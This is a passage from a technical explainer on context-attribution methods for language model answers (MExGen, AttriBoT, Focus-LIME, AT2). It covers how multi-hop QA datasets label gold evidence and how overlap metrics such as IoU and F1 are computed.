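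Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several ways of turning an answer into a number. Their method, MExGen, uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens when the interface provides it. Otherwise it regenerates the answer under each mask and applies one of five similarity measures:

- the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two answers
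- BERTScore, which matches the words of the two answers using a language model's embeddings
- BARTScore, the probability that a separate model would write the original answer after reading the new one
- the same calculation with a model trained to write summaries
- the log-odds that the original answer implies the new one, according to a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another

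The last measure should handle the film question better than a plain distance, since "Peru" implies a reworded "Peru" but does not imply "Chile".

These text-only measures are imperfect replacements for log-probability because they rank the parts of a text somewhat differently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings on two models whose probabilities they could read. For news summaries by the model DistilBART, the average rank correlation between text-only and log-probability scores was 0.43 to 0.58. For answers by Flan-T5-Large to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset with paragraph-long contexts, it was 0.44 to 0.47. The text-only measures agreed much better with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95 on the summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 on the questions. Two text-only measures can therefore agree closely even when neither closely matches the log-probability ranking.

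MExGen could still identify text that mattered to the answer when it used text-only scores. Deleting the text it ranked highest by BERTScore could lower the answer's log-probability more than deleting the text ranked highest by PartitionSHAP, an existing method that uses the log-probability itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available, and their results suggest that BERTScore is the closest substitute.

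Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners. 57% judged the BERTScore explanations better at showing how the model produced its summary, while 35% chose the log-probability explanations. They infer that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. The survey is weak support for this because it measures plausibility, and they list the difference between perceived and actual fidelity as a limitation.

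### What random generation adds

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "Peru" 90% of the time, and the context contains 40 irrelevant sentences whose removal leaves that rate unchanged. A leave-one-out test that generates one new answer per mask will get a different answer for about four of the irrelevant sentences, which will make them look as influential as s4.

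Averaging over many answers reduces this noise slowly. Suppose that keeping a certain sentence raises the rate of "Peru" from 0.8 to 0.9. With 32 random masks and one answer each, about 16 answers come from prompts that keep the sentence and 16 from prompts that remove it. The difference between the two observed rates then has a standard error of 0.125, which is larger than the 0.10 difference the researcher wants to measure. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 200 answers, while an interface that returned probabilities would give the 0.8 and 0.9 directly.

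Making the model always choose its most probable token removes most of the noise, but it also hides changes in probability that are too small to change the output. If masking a sentence lowers the probability of "Peru" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still writes "Peru", and the masked sentence scores zero.

Dehghani and colleagues repeated one gSMILE explanation ten times, with 64 altered prompts in each run. The standard deviation of a word's score was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude 2.1 and 0.066 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These figures come from a single six-word prompt and combine variation from new masks with variation from new answers. Running the same masks twice would separate the two.

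The surrogate's fit to that prompt also got worse as the number of altered prompts grew. After adjustment for the number of words, the surrogate for GPT-3.5 explained 64% of the variance in the distances with 32 altered prompts and 41% with 256. For Llama 3.1, the figure fell from 64% to 22%. Some of the unexplained variance may come from randomness in generation, which no function of the mask can predict, and some may come from words that act together.

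### Scoring large units first

The number of calls depends on how many units need a score, so MExGen starts with large ones. It scores paragraphs or sentences, rescales the scores to the range −1 to 1, and selects the units that score above a set threshold and are among the k highest. It splits only these into phrases or words, then repeats the scoring with the mixture of sizes. For the film question, it might score all six sentences and then split s4 into "Marta Ruiz", "was born in" and "Lima, Peru". The next round would have eight units to score, whereas splitting every sentence into three would give 18.

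MExGen can compute the scores at each level by leave-one-out, by a form of Shapley value that considers only neighbouring units, or by a modified LIME called C-LIME. C-LIME uses about five or ten masks per unit, while LIME defaults to several thousand masks whatever the length of the text. Each C-LIME mask hides only a few units, so the masked inputs stay close to the full context.

For 41 sentences, C-LIME would need 205 to 410 calls, compared with 42 for leave-one-out. The extra calls bring only a small gain in the published results. Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, measured how far the answer moved from the original, and computed the area under the resulting curve. For Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, the area was 56.4 with C-LIME, 54.9 with leave-one-out, and 38.5 with PartitionSHAP.

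An even cheaper option for a closed model is to ask it which parts of the text mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rank the parts of news articles it had summarised. On the same kind of deletion test, these rankings scored 10.5 and 13.5 on two datasets, compared with 12.7 and 14.1 for C-LIME with BARTScore. The test favours C-LIME because it also used BARTScore to measure changes in the answer, so the real gap may be smaller.

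### Shortcuts for leave-one-out scores

A stand-in model can deal with both obstacles. The researcher gives the original model's answer to a smaller or open model and records the probability that model assigns to the answer under each mask. Picov and Goru's RoPE-LIME explains closed models in this way.

*AttriBoT* combines stand-in models with three other shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out scores. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, so the approximations could be compared with that model's exact scores.

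One shortcut is to reuse stored computation. A language model calculates internal values for each token from the tokens before it, so removing sentence 30 leaves the values for the first 29 sentences unchanged, and the software can reuse them. This saves about half the computation in theory and made the scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice. It changes the scores only by rounding error, but it requires control over how the model runs.

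AttriBoT also scores paragraphs before sentences. It removes each paragraph in turn and keeps the few whose removal lowers the log-probability most. It then joins them into a shorter context and runs leave-one-out on their sentences. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

That figure only covers effects within a paragraph, so it is less reassuring for multi-hop questions than it looks. Two paragraphs that contain the same fact can both get low leave-one-out scores and be dropped before the method scores their sentences. The AttriBoT paper recommends removing duplicate text first, but this can miss passages that state the same fact in different words.

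The third shortcut replaces the 70B model with a smaller Llama model. Across sentences in HotpotQA, the 8B model's leave-one-out scores correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70B model, and even the 1B model's scores correlated at 0.88.

Pruning uses the smaller 8B model more cautiously. The 8B model scores every sentence, and the 70B model then rescores only the highest-ranking ones in a shortened context. To check what this misses, the researchers used an outlier test to find the sentences with unusually high scores under the 70B model. The 8B model's ten highest-ranking sentences included 85% of them. The second stage could not recover the other 15%, because the 70B model would never rescore them.

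Together, these shortcuts can compute the scores more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than the 70B model generates the answer. With similar or less compute, they also identified the 70B model's top-scoring sentences better than most of the alternatives tested, which included ContextCite and attention weights.

### When a stand-in describes the original model

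A stand-in's scores show which text makes the answer likely for the stand-in. They describe the original model only if both models depend on the context in the same way, and giving the stand-in the original answer does not guarantee this. Suppose a large closed model learned from its training data that Marta Ruiz was born in Peru, but the small open model used as its stand-in did not. Hiding s4 sharply lowers the small model's probability for "Peru", so s4 gets a high score, even though the large model would have answered "Peru" without s4.

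This error would raise the overlap with gold evidence, because the stand-in's scores would match s4 and a perfect explanation of the large model would not. The AttriBoT experiments give some reason for concern, since the shortcuts reduced agreement with HotpotQA's annotations less than they reduced agreement with the 70B model's own scores.

The correlation of 0.94 is direct evidence that Llama's 8B and 70B models depend on HotpotQA contexts in similar ways. But most sentences in these contexts are irrelevant and probably score near zero for both models, so a few large scores can dominate the correlation. The correlation could stay high even if the models differed on a minority of questions, such as those that only the larger model can answer from training.

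*AttriBoT* tested stand-ins from other model families, pairing Llama 70B with Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 72B with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The shortcuts remained useful, but the approximation was somewhat less accurate than with a smaller model from the same family. Someone explaining a closed model may have no open model from its family to use. They also cannot calculate the correlation that would show whether a stand-in is good enough, because that requires the closed model's own probabilities.

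The researcher can still do a rough check with text alone by hiding the sentences that the stand-in ranks highest, collecting 20 new answers from the closed model, and comparing them with 20 answers to the full context. If "Peru" is just as common in both sets, those sentences were not necessary for that answer. If "Peru" becomes rare, at least some of them mattered, but the check does not show whether the stand-in ranked them in the right order.

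### Narrowing the text with Focus-LIME

It is safer to use the stand-in only to find the relevant part of a document, then query the original model for the final scores. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this to score individual words in long documents. With 1,000 masks and a 6,000-word contract, LIME has fewer measurements than coefficients, and the few words that matter are hard to find among thousands of noisy scores. Narrowing the search to 100 words first means the same 1,000 masks provide ten measurements per word.

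Focus-LIME splits the document into paragraphs, scores them by running LIME on the stand-in model, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It splits these into sentences and repeats the process until the remaining text is short enough. For each mask, it then gives the original model the whole document but drops each word in the selected region with 50% probability. AttriBoT's second stage instead deletes the text that ranked low. If the discarded text repeats the key fact, Focus-LIME leaves that copy in place under every mask, so the selected copy may score low, whereas AttriBoT removes the other copy and may give the selected one a high score.

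Liu and colleagues tested the method on yes/no questions about legal contracts (the CUAD dataset) and scientific papers (Qasper), with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the stand-in. They deleted the highest-scoring words and recorded how far the probability of the original answer fell, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words.

| Method | Contracts, GPT-4o | Contracts, DeepSeek V3 | Papers, GPT-4o | Papers, DeepSeek V3 |
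|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on the whole document | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand-in alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME, original model narrows the text | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.291 | 0.273 |
| Focus-LIME, stand-in narrows the text | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

Narrowing the text with the stand-in worked about as well as narrowing it with the original model, which suggests that similar passages are relevant to both models. The zeros for the stand-in alone do not establish whether its scores apply to the original model, because the stand-in had to score every word of the whole document at once, with 10,000 masks, and so faced the same difficulty as LIME. A fairer test would use the stand-in both to narrow the text and to score the remaining words, but Liu and colleagues do not report that combination.

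They also tried narrowing on film reviews, which averaged only 228 words. The best explanation found at any stage of the narrowing produced a fall in probability that was 11.4% larger on average than the original explanation's, and 32.2% larger when they deleted ten words. Choosing the best of many explanations after measuring them would produce some improvement by chance, so the benefit for short texts is probably smaller.

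### Learning from attention

The methods above all need new masks for every answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed Attribution with Attention (AT2) to avoid this by using attention weights, which a model already computes while it generates text. These weights determine how much information each new token draws from each earlier token. Each layer of the model has many attention heads, and each head computes its own weights. Some heads seem to track relevant facts, while others put their weight on unrelated text, so a plain average over all heads can be misleading.

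AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. Its score for source i is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

where L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads in each layer, and A_ℓh(i) is the attention from head h in layer ℓ to all the tokens of source i, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θ_ℓh belongs to the model and stays the same for every question. To find the coefficients, AT2 masks random sources in a set of training examples and chooses the values that best predict the resulting changes in the answer's probability. A new answer then needs only its attention weights and this weighted sum.

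Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that use many masks per answer, with several times less computation, and that it still works where a plain average of attention weights is quite inaccurate. They also used the scores to remove less important text from HotpotQA contexts, which improved the models' answers. AT2 reduces the computation needed to explain a model but does not help with closed models, since a company that withholds token probabilities is unlikely to provide attention weights. It applies one set of coefficients to every question, so its scores may be less reliable on material that differs from the training examples.

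### The cost for 41 sentences

HotpotQA contexts in the AttriBoT experiments averaged 41.2 sentences, 9.9 paragraphs and 1,249 tokens. A rough comparison can assume 41 sentences of 30 tokens each in ten paragraphs, ignoring the short question and answer. The full-context probability is already available from when the model wrote the answer, so it requires no extra call.

Leave-one-out makes 41 calls with 40 sentences each, or 1,640 sentences in total. With 32 random masks, each call contains 20.5 sentences on average, or 656 across all calls. Two-stage scoring starts with ten calls that each leave out one paragraph, which contain 369 sentences altogether. If it keeps three paragraphs with 12 sentences between them, it then makes one call with all 12 and 12 calls that each leave out one sentence, which adds 144 sentences.

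| Method | Model calls | Sentences processed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 41 | 1,640 | 49,200 |
| 32 random masks | 32 | 656 | 19,680 |
| Two-stage scoring | 23 | 513 | 15,390 |

Reusing stored computation reduces the number of sentences the model must process to 820 for leave-one-out and about 260 for two-stage scoring. It saves little for random masks, because two of them usually differ within the first few sentences. Running the two-stage version on a 1B model instead of a 70B model divides the computation by another 70. The total is then about 1/440 of the computation for exact leave-one-out on the large model, which is consistent with the measured speedup of more than 300 times.

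Text-only access affects the totals much more than the choice of method. With 20 generated answers per mask, leave-one-out takes 820 generations and two-stage scoring takes 460, compared with the 640 calculated earlier for 32 random masks. If an open stand-in model scores the sentences instead, checking its top choices on the closed model takes 40 generations, 20 with the full context and 20 with the shortened one.

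## What annotated supporting evidence records and when models depend on it

Checking any method's attribution scores against a dataset requires a list of the sources that count as gold evidence. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue all provide such lists. Their makers compiled the lists in different ways, and did so before anyone chose a model to explain, so the labels cannot record which sources that model used.

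### Who or what marked the evidence

To build HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that needed both. For about three quarters of the questions, one paragraph linked to the subject of the other, and that subject could connect two facts, as Marta Ruiz does in the film example. The remaining questions compared two similar things, such as two basketball players. Each worker then marked the sentences that determine the answer. The researchers used a word-matching search to find eight other paragraphs that resembled the question and shuffled these distractors with the two gold paragraphs.

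Workers could mark more than an answer requires. One question is about the former band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the band's album "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, and the gold evidence is five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs. Two of the five come from a paragraph about a Malfunkshun album, which mentions that the band's singer, Andrew Wood, later joined Mother Love Bone and died in 1990. A reader could answer from those two sentences alone. The other three help to confirm that Wood is the right person, though one of them gives only the place and year Mother Love Bone formed. If a model answered from the album paragraph, a faithful explanation would match two of the five gold sentences.

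Software, rather than people, marked the evidence in 2WikiMultiHopQA. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated its 192,606 questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a question asking for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, was made from one fact naming the earl's father and another naming the father's father. The software then labelled the sentences where it found those names as gold. For questions that link two facts like this, the first paragraph had to mention the linking person or thing but not the answer.

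Most 2WikiMultiHopQA questions have two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. Questions that compare facts about linked people, such as which of two films has the older director, have four gold paragraphs and six distractors. Ho and colleagues chose distractors about the same types of things as the gold paragraphs, which makes the gold paragraphs harder to pick out by type.

Each MuSiQue question combines several single-step questions. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) describes the questions as needing two to four steps, with 20 paragraphs supplied for each. The gold labels apply to whole paragraphs. If each step has one gold paragraph, a question has 16 to 18 distractors.

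| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the questions | Crowd workers | Templates and Wikidata | Combined single-step questions |
| Origin of the sentence labels | Crowd workers | Software | None, labels cover paragraphs |
| Gold paragraphs | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Distractor paragraphs | 8 | 8 or 6 | 16 to 18 |

Researchers don't always count gold evidence in the same unit. *QAScore* (2022) reports an average of 41 sentences per HotpotQA question, close to the 41.2 in *AttriBoT*, and an average of eight sentences for the supporting facts. The 41 sentences are spread over ten paragraphs, about four in each, so two complete gold paragraphs would contain about eight. The average of eight therefore probably includes every sentence in the gold paragraphs, even those that no worker marked. An overlap score based on that count would not be comparable with one based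 on the marked sentences.

### Matching the labels to the scored sources

A HotpotQA label consists of a paragraph title and a sentence number, so the sources have to follow the dataset's sentence boundaries. Suppose the six film sentences form one paragraph and s2 reads "Film X reached cinemas on Oct. 5, 1994." A general-purpose sentence splitter might cut it after "Oct.", which would turn six sentences into seven. The label for sentence 4 would then point to s3, about filming in Portugal, and a correct explanation would appear to have missed the birthplace.

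The matching itself can work as follows:

1. Load the sentences exactly as the dataset divides them, and store each one with its paragraph title and its number in that paragraph.
2. Build the input for the model from these stored sentences, recording the position of each source in the mask.
3. Look up each gold title and number, and mark that source as gold.
4. Print a sample of gold sentences next to their questions to catch errors such as counting from one when the labels count from zero.

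Storing the title also distinguishes identical sentences in different paragraphs, but it doesn't help when a distractor states a gold fact in other words. If another paragraph in the film context said that Ruiz "grew up in Lima, the city of her birth", the model could take the birthplace from there, and an accurate explanation would name a sentence with no gold label. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) lists unmarked alternative evidence as a limitation of its work on all three datasets. A researcher can search the distractors for the answer text and check the matches by hand, though this finds only copies of the final fact.

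Software often cuts prompts at a maximum length, which can also remove evidence before the model reads it. Liao and colleagues checked 1,000 prompts per dataset with a limit of 3,072 tokens. The limit cut one prompt from HotpotQA, two from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 140 from MuSiQue. Only 91 of those 140 still contained all the gold text that the check could identify, though the check required exact matches and may have missed some gold text that was still there. A gold paragraph beyond the cut cannot have influenced the answer, so leaving it on the gold list would penalise accurate explanations. Checking the gold list against the shortened prompt avoids this error.

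### Copying paragraph labels to sentences

MuSiQue labels whole paragraphs, so its labels don't fit methods that score sentences. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works around this by copying each paragraph's label to every sentence in it. It uses the copied labels to train a small network that ranks sentences, so that a system can drop the lowest-ranked ones before a language model reads the rest. The network learns to rank gold sentences above the others from the labels alone, so it doesn't explain any language model's answer, but its results show what the copied labels reward.

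On MuSiQue, the network ranked a random gold sentence above a random non-gold one about 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the best of the other rankers. Chen and colleagues then kept about half of each context and had GPT-5.4 answer the questions. With the better of two sentence-trained versions of the network, 44.1% of the answers exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 46.6% for a version trained on MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries and passages. With the whole context, 53.3% matched.

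Chen and colleagues attribute the gap of 2.5 percentage points to the copied labels. A gold paragraph typically has one or two sentences that are necessary for the answer, and copying also marks the filler around them as gold. This explanation is reasonable, but the two versions of the network also had different training questions and texts, and the gap comes from a single run on about 1,000 questions.

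Copied labels would distort a test of masking explanations in the same way. Suppose a question has three gold paragraphs of five sentences each, and the model used one sentence from each paragraph. Copying the paragraph labels to the sentences produces 15 gold sentences. An accurate explanation would give high scores to three of them and scores near zero to the other 12, so it would seem to miss most of the evidence. A method that gave a high score to every sentence on the right topic would match the labels much better. Researchers can avoid this problem on MuSiQue by using paragraphs as the sources, either masking whole paragraphs or adding up the sentence scores within each one.

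### Answering with less than the marked evidence

A question can look as if it needs two facts when one is enough. If s4 were the only sentence in the film context that gave anyone's country of birth, a model could answer "Peru" without working out who directed the film. s6 prevents this by also giving the composer's country of birth. Yang and colleagues give an example with two bands, Iron Maiden from the UK and AC/DC from Australia. Answering "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" requires only the article on Iron Maiden, while answering whether both bands come from the same country requires both articles.

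Yang and colleagues removed many such questions from HotpotQA's evaluation sets. They sampled questions from the most productive workers, and if nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions to an "easy" part of the training data. They moved 18,089 questions this way. They then checked a sample of development set questions by hand and judged 92% of them to be multi-hop.

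Models still found shortcuts in HotpotQA. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) cites four papers on patterns in the dataset that let a system answer without multi-hop reasoning. Ho and colleagues cite two 2019 analyses, by Min and colleagues and by Chen and Durrett, which found that many of the questions did not require multi-hop reasoning. A person may judge that a question requires both paragraphs because careful reasoning would use both, but a model may answer it with less reasoning.

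Ho and colleagues wanted their templates to guarantee that questions needed more than one step, and they tested the questions with a single-hop model, which is designed to answer from a single paragraph. They trained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until it had attempted every question. Its average answer F1 was 86.7%. Answer F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, unlike the F1 that compares selected sources with gold ones. They moved all the questions the model solved, 154,878 of 192,606 (80%), into the training data.

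They also report that a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 points lower on their dataset than on HotpotQA, and conclude that many of their questions need several steps. If they used their development or test questions for this comparison, part of the gap comes from how they selected those questions, because both sets contain only questions that a single-hop model had already failed.

A system can find every gold sentence without combining them. It could pick s1 because it mentions film X and s4 because it mentions a birthplace, without noticing that both are about Ruiz. Researchers call this disconnected reasoning. Ho and colleagues repeat an earlier objection that choosing supporting sentences is a yes-or-no decision about each one, so it cannot show whether a system reasoned from one sentence to the next. Partly for this reason, they added the underlying Wikidata facts to each question, so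 that a system can be asked for the links as well as the sentences.

### Shortcuts and memory in newer models

The single-hop tests used models from around 2019 and 2020. Newer language models are trained on far more text, including Wikipedia, the source of both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their training data may also include the questions. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) notes that HotpotQA's test sets are not public, so researchers who need the labelled context use the training and development questions, which anyone can download with their answers.

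Liao and colleagues measured how much a newer open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, depends on the gold evidence. They trained small add-on components for the model to answer questions from each dataset, and compared a version that saw only the questions with one that saw the full contexts. They also tested removing gold evidence from the input after training.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
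|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.748 | 0.694 | 0.562 |
| Question only | 0.280 | 0.315 | 0.144 |
| Fall after removing all gold evidence | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Fall after replacing one gold paragraph | 0.269 | 0.406 | 0.337 |

Removing all the gold evidence reduced the score to roughly the question-only level. Removing a matched set of distractors changed the score by at most 0.063 and often raised it. This model therefore depended heavily on the gold evidence as a group. The question-only scores don't directly measure what share of answers the model remembered, because answer F1 gives partial credit and a model can guess yes-or-no answers.

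Individual pieces of gold evidence mattered less than the full set, especially on HotpotQA, where replacing one gold paragraph with a distractor reduced performance about half as much as removing them all. The comparison is inexact because the replacement test used contexts shortened to five paragraphs and included only questions whose shortened context had all the gold evidence. Still, the model could apparently often answer HotpotQA questions with one gold paragraph missing.

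Chen and colleagues, who were studying compression rather than shortcuts, report a more striking result for GPT-5.4. They used their ranking network to cut HotpotQA contexts to smaller and smaller sizes.

| Context kept | Exact matches | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.1% | 0.845 |
| 50.8% | 77.4% | 0.830 |
| 6.6% | 62.9% | 0.683 |
| 3.1% | 57.6% | 0.627 |

In a 41-sentence context, 3.1% is slightly more than one sentence. One sentence rarely contains facts from two different paragraphs, yet GPT-5.4 kept nearly three quarters of its exact matches. It must often have supplied the missing fact from training, guessed it, or not needed it. Testing it without any context would help distinguish memorized facts from shortcuts. Either way, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a strong model uses all the marked sentences whenever it answers a HotpotQA question correctly.

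The difference between the two models may come partly from training. Liao and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of examples whose context contained the answer, which could have taught it to rely on the context. GPT-5.4 is also probably much larger and likely remembers more facts. Researchers therefore need to measure dependence on the gold evidence for the particular model and prompt they want to explain.

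### Four combinations of model and explanation

How to interpret an overlap score depends on whether the model used the gold evidence and whether the explanation is right about that. Both are unknown, so the film question has four possible cases.

| | Explanation names s1 and s4 | Explanation names something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model used s1 and s4 | Faithful, high overlap | Unfaithful, low overlap |
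| Model did not use s1 and s4 | Unfaithful, high overlap | Possibly faithful, low overlap |

In the top row, overlap scores the explanations correctly. In the bottom row, it gives a high score to an explanation that names sentences the model did not rely on. The bottom-right explanation is only possibly faithful because it could still name the wrong sentence, such as s3 when the model relied on s6. Overlap gives a score of zero whether the explanation names s3 or s6.

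The proportion of questions in the bottom row can affect whether overlap with the gold evidence ranks methods correctly. Suppose a model uses the gold evidence on 70% of questions. Method A describes the model correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the model used the gold evidence. Method B always names the gold evidence. If A names the gold evidence whenever it is wrong about the other 30% of questions, it matches the gold evidence on 66% of all questions (63% plus 3%), and B matches it on 100%. But A is faithful on 90% of questions and B on only 70%. If the model always used the gold evidence, A would score 90% on both measures and B 100%, so overlap would rank them correctly.

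Jain and Garimella trained RoBERTa, a relatively small language model, to rate how useful a paragraph is for answering a question. To create the training ratings, they had OpenAI's o1 reason through each question and cite the paragraphs it used, then had GPT-4o rate each paragraph's part in that reasoning. The trained rater takes one question and one paragraph at a time as input. Its top two choices were gold paragraphs 88% of the time on HotpotQA and 95% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Since its input includes nothing about the model that answers the question, it would choose the same paragraphs whether that model used them, recalled the answer from training or misread a distractor.

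A masking method can also end up in the bottom-left cell, though less obviously, if it takes its scores from a stand-in model that depends on s4 while the original model has memorized the birthplace.

### When the answer is wrong

When a model answers wrongly, as with "Chile" in the film example, the gold evidence no longer corresponds to the answer being explained. Wrong answers are common on some datasets. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was given the whole context and failed to match the reference exactly on 21% of HotpotQA questions, 14% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 47% of MuSiQue questions. Some of these answers were probably correct but worded differently.

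The gold evidence can also contribute to a wrong answer. Liao and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question about the lead character in the 1960s sitcom *Get Smart*. The gold paragraphs are about a later *Get Smart* film and the actress Barbara Feldon. A model trained on contexts in their original order answered "Agent 99", while one trained with the gold paragraphs first gave the correct answer, Maxwell Smart. Feldon played Agent 99, so the wrong answer may well have come from her paragraph. If it did, a faithful explanation would identify gold evidence that does not support the answer.

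One way to avoid the mismatch is to measure the probability of the correct answer under each mask, whatever the model wrote. The scores then show which text makes "Peru" more probable, but not why the model said "Chile". Excluding wrong answers also avoids the mismatch, but it leaves out the cases where a user most needs an explanation. Reporting results separately for correct and wrong answers at least prevents the model's errors from being counted as errors in the explanation. Otherwise, a method could appear to improve simply because the researcher applied it to a more accurate model.

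### Keeping only questions that depend on the gold evidence

A researcher can try to limit the test to the top row of the table by keeping only questions that the model under study answers correctly with the full context, fails with no context, and fails whenever any one gold source is removed. In the film example, the model must answer "Peru" when given all six sentences, but not when given none or when s1 or s4 alone is removed.

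The test with no context filters out questions that the model can answer entirely from memory. It misses cases where the model knows who directed film X but not where she was born, because the model then fails without context. Removing s1 catches this case, because the model still answers "Peru" from s4. Removing one source at a time also catches questions that can be answered from one paragraph alone, and questions where a distractor repeats a gold fact.

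In a no-context test, a model told to answer only from the supplied text may reply that the text doesn't contain the answer, even if it could answer correctly without the text. The prompt should therefore ask for the model's best answer. If the model samples its answers, a single failure could be due to chance, so the researcher needs several answers per condition or a threshold for the probability of the correct answer.

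Screening could discard most of a dataset. GPT-5.4's exact-match rate fell from 79.1% with the full context to 57.6% with about one sentence. If the model also answered every question in that 57.6% correctly with the full context, only about 27% of its correct full-context answers depended on seeing more than that sentence. The remaining questions are likely to involve more obscure facts, so results from them may not apply to ordinary questions.

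Using gold labels is much better justified for the remaining questions, because removing any gold source changes the model's answer. But the screen is biased toward leave-one-out. It keeps only questions where removing any one gold source has a large effect, so the gold sources will get high leave-one-out scores almost by definition. In the earlier two-sentence example, the screen keeps the case where the answer needs both sentences and discards the case where either is enough, in which leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of 0. Shapley values or random masks have the advantage on the discarded questions.

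Random masks may even do worse on the screened questions than on the originals. Suppose a MuSiQue question has four gold paragraphs and the model is unlikely to give the answer without all four. If each paragraph has a 50% chance of staying, only one mask in 16 keeps all four. A sample of 32 masks contains two such masks on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Leave-one-out needs 20 masked inputs for the same question, and each of the four that omit a gold paragraph makes the answer improbable. A comparison on these questions would favour leave-one-out, even if the other methods describe the model better on the questions that the screen removed.

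A less biased screen treats the gold evidence as a group. It keeps a question if the model answers correctly with the full context and with the gold sources alone, but not when all the gold sources are removed. This keeps questions where two gold sentences contain the same fact, so it doesn't favor leave-one-out in advance. However, it shows less about whether the model uses each source. If the model can recall the director's name without s1, the question would pass all three checks even though the model uses only s4, and a faithful explanation would lose credit for omitting s1. Testing every method on both sets of questions would reveal some of the bias. If leave-one-out does best only on the questions chosen by single removals, the screen is a likely reason.

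## How IoU, F1 and AUROC are calculated

Once the gold labels match the scored sources, each question has a list of scores and a list of labels, which each metric reduces to a single number. IoU and F1 compare the gold sources with a set of selected sources, so the researcher must first decide how many of the highest-scoring sources to select. AUROC uses the order of all the scores and needs no selection.

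Suppose a masking method gives the six film sentences these scores for the answer "Peru":

| Rank | Sentence | Score | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s4, Ruiz's birthplace | 0.50 | yes |
| 2 | s6, the composer's birthplace | 0.20 | no |
| 3 | s3, filming in Portugal | 0.10 | no |
| 4 | s1, the director's name | 0.05 | yes |
| 5 | s5, studies in Madrid | 0.02 | no |
| 6 | s2, the release date | 0 | no |

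### Precision, recall, F1 and IoU

Let S be the set of selected sources, G the set of gold sources, and |S| the number of sources in S. Precision is the share of the selected sources that are gold, and recall is the share of the gold sources that the selection includes:

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low. IoU, short for intersection over union, divides the number of sources in both sets by the number in at least one:

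$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

Selecting the top two sentences gives S = {s4, s6}, while G = {s1, s4}. One sentence is in both sets and three are in at least one, so precision and recall are both 1/2, F1 is 0.5 and IoU is 1/3. On a context this short, these scores are no better than those from selecting all six sentences, which would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 1/3, leaving F1 and IoU unchanged.

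For a single question, F1 and IoU contain the same information. Let t be the number of sources in both sets and n = |S| + |G|. Then F1 = 2t/n, so t/n = F1/2. The union has n − t members, because adding the two sets counts the shared sources twice. Dividing the top and bottom of IoU by n gives

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{t}{n-t} = \frac{t/n}{1 - t/n} = \frac{F_1/2}{1 - F_1/2} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so an F1 of 0.5 gives an IoU of 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Because IoU always rises with F1, both measures give the same ranking when two explanations of the same answer are compared with the labels.

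IoU and F1 can rank two methods differently when averaged over questions. Suppose method A has an F1 of 0.5 on each of five questions, and method B has an F1 of 1 on two of them and 0 on the other three. A has the higher mean F1 (0.5 against 0.4), but B has the higher mean IoU (0.4 against 0.33). A partial match scores lower on IoU than on F1, so averaging IoU instead of F1 favours a method that is exactly right on some questions and completely wrong on others.

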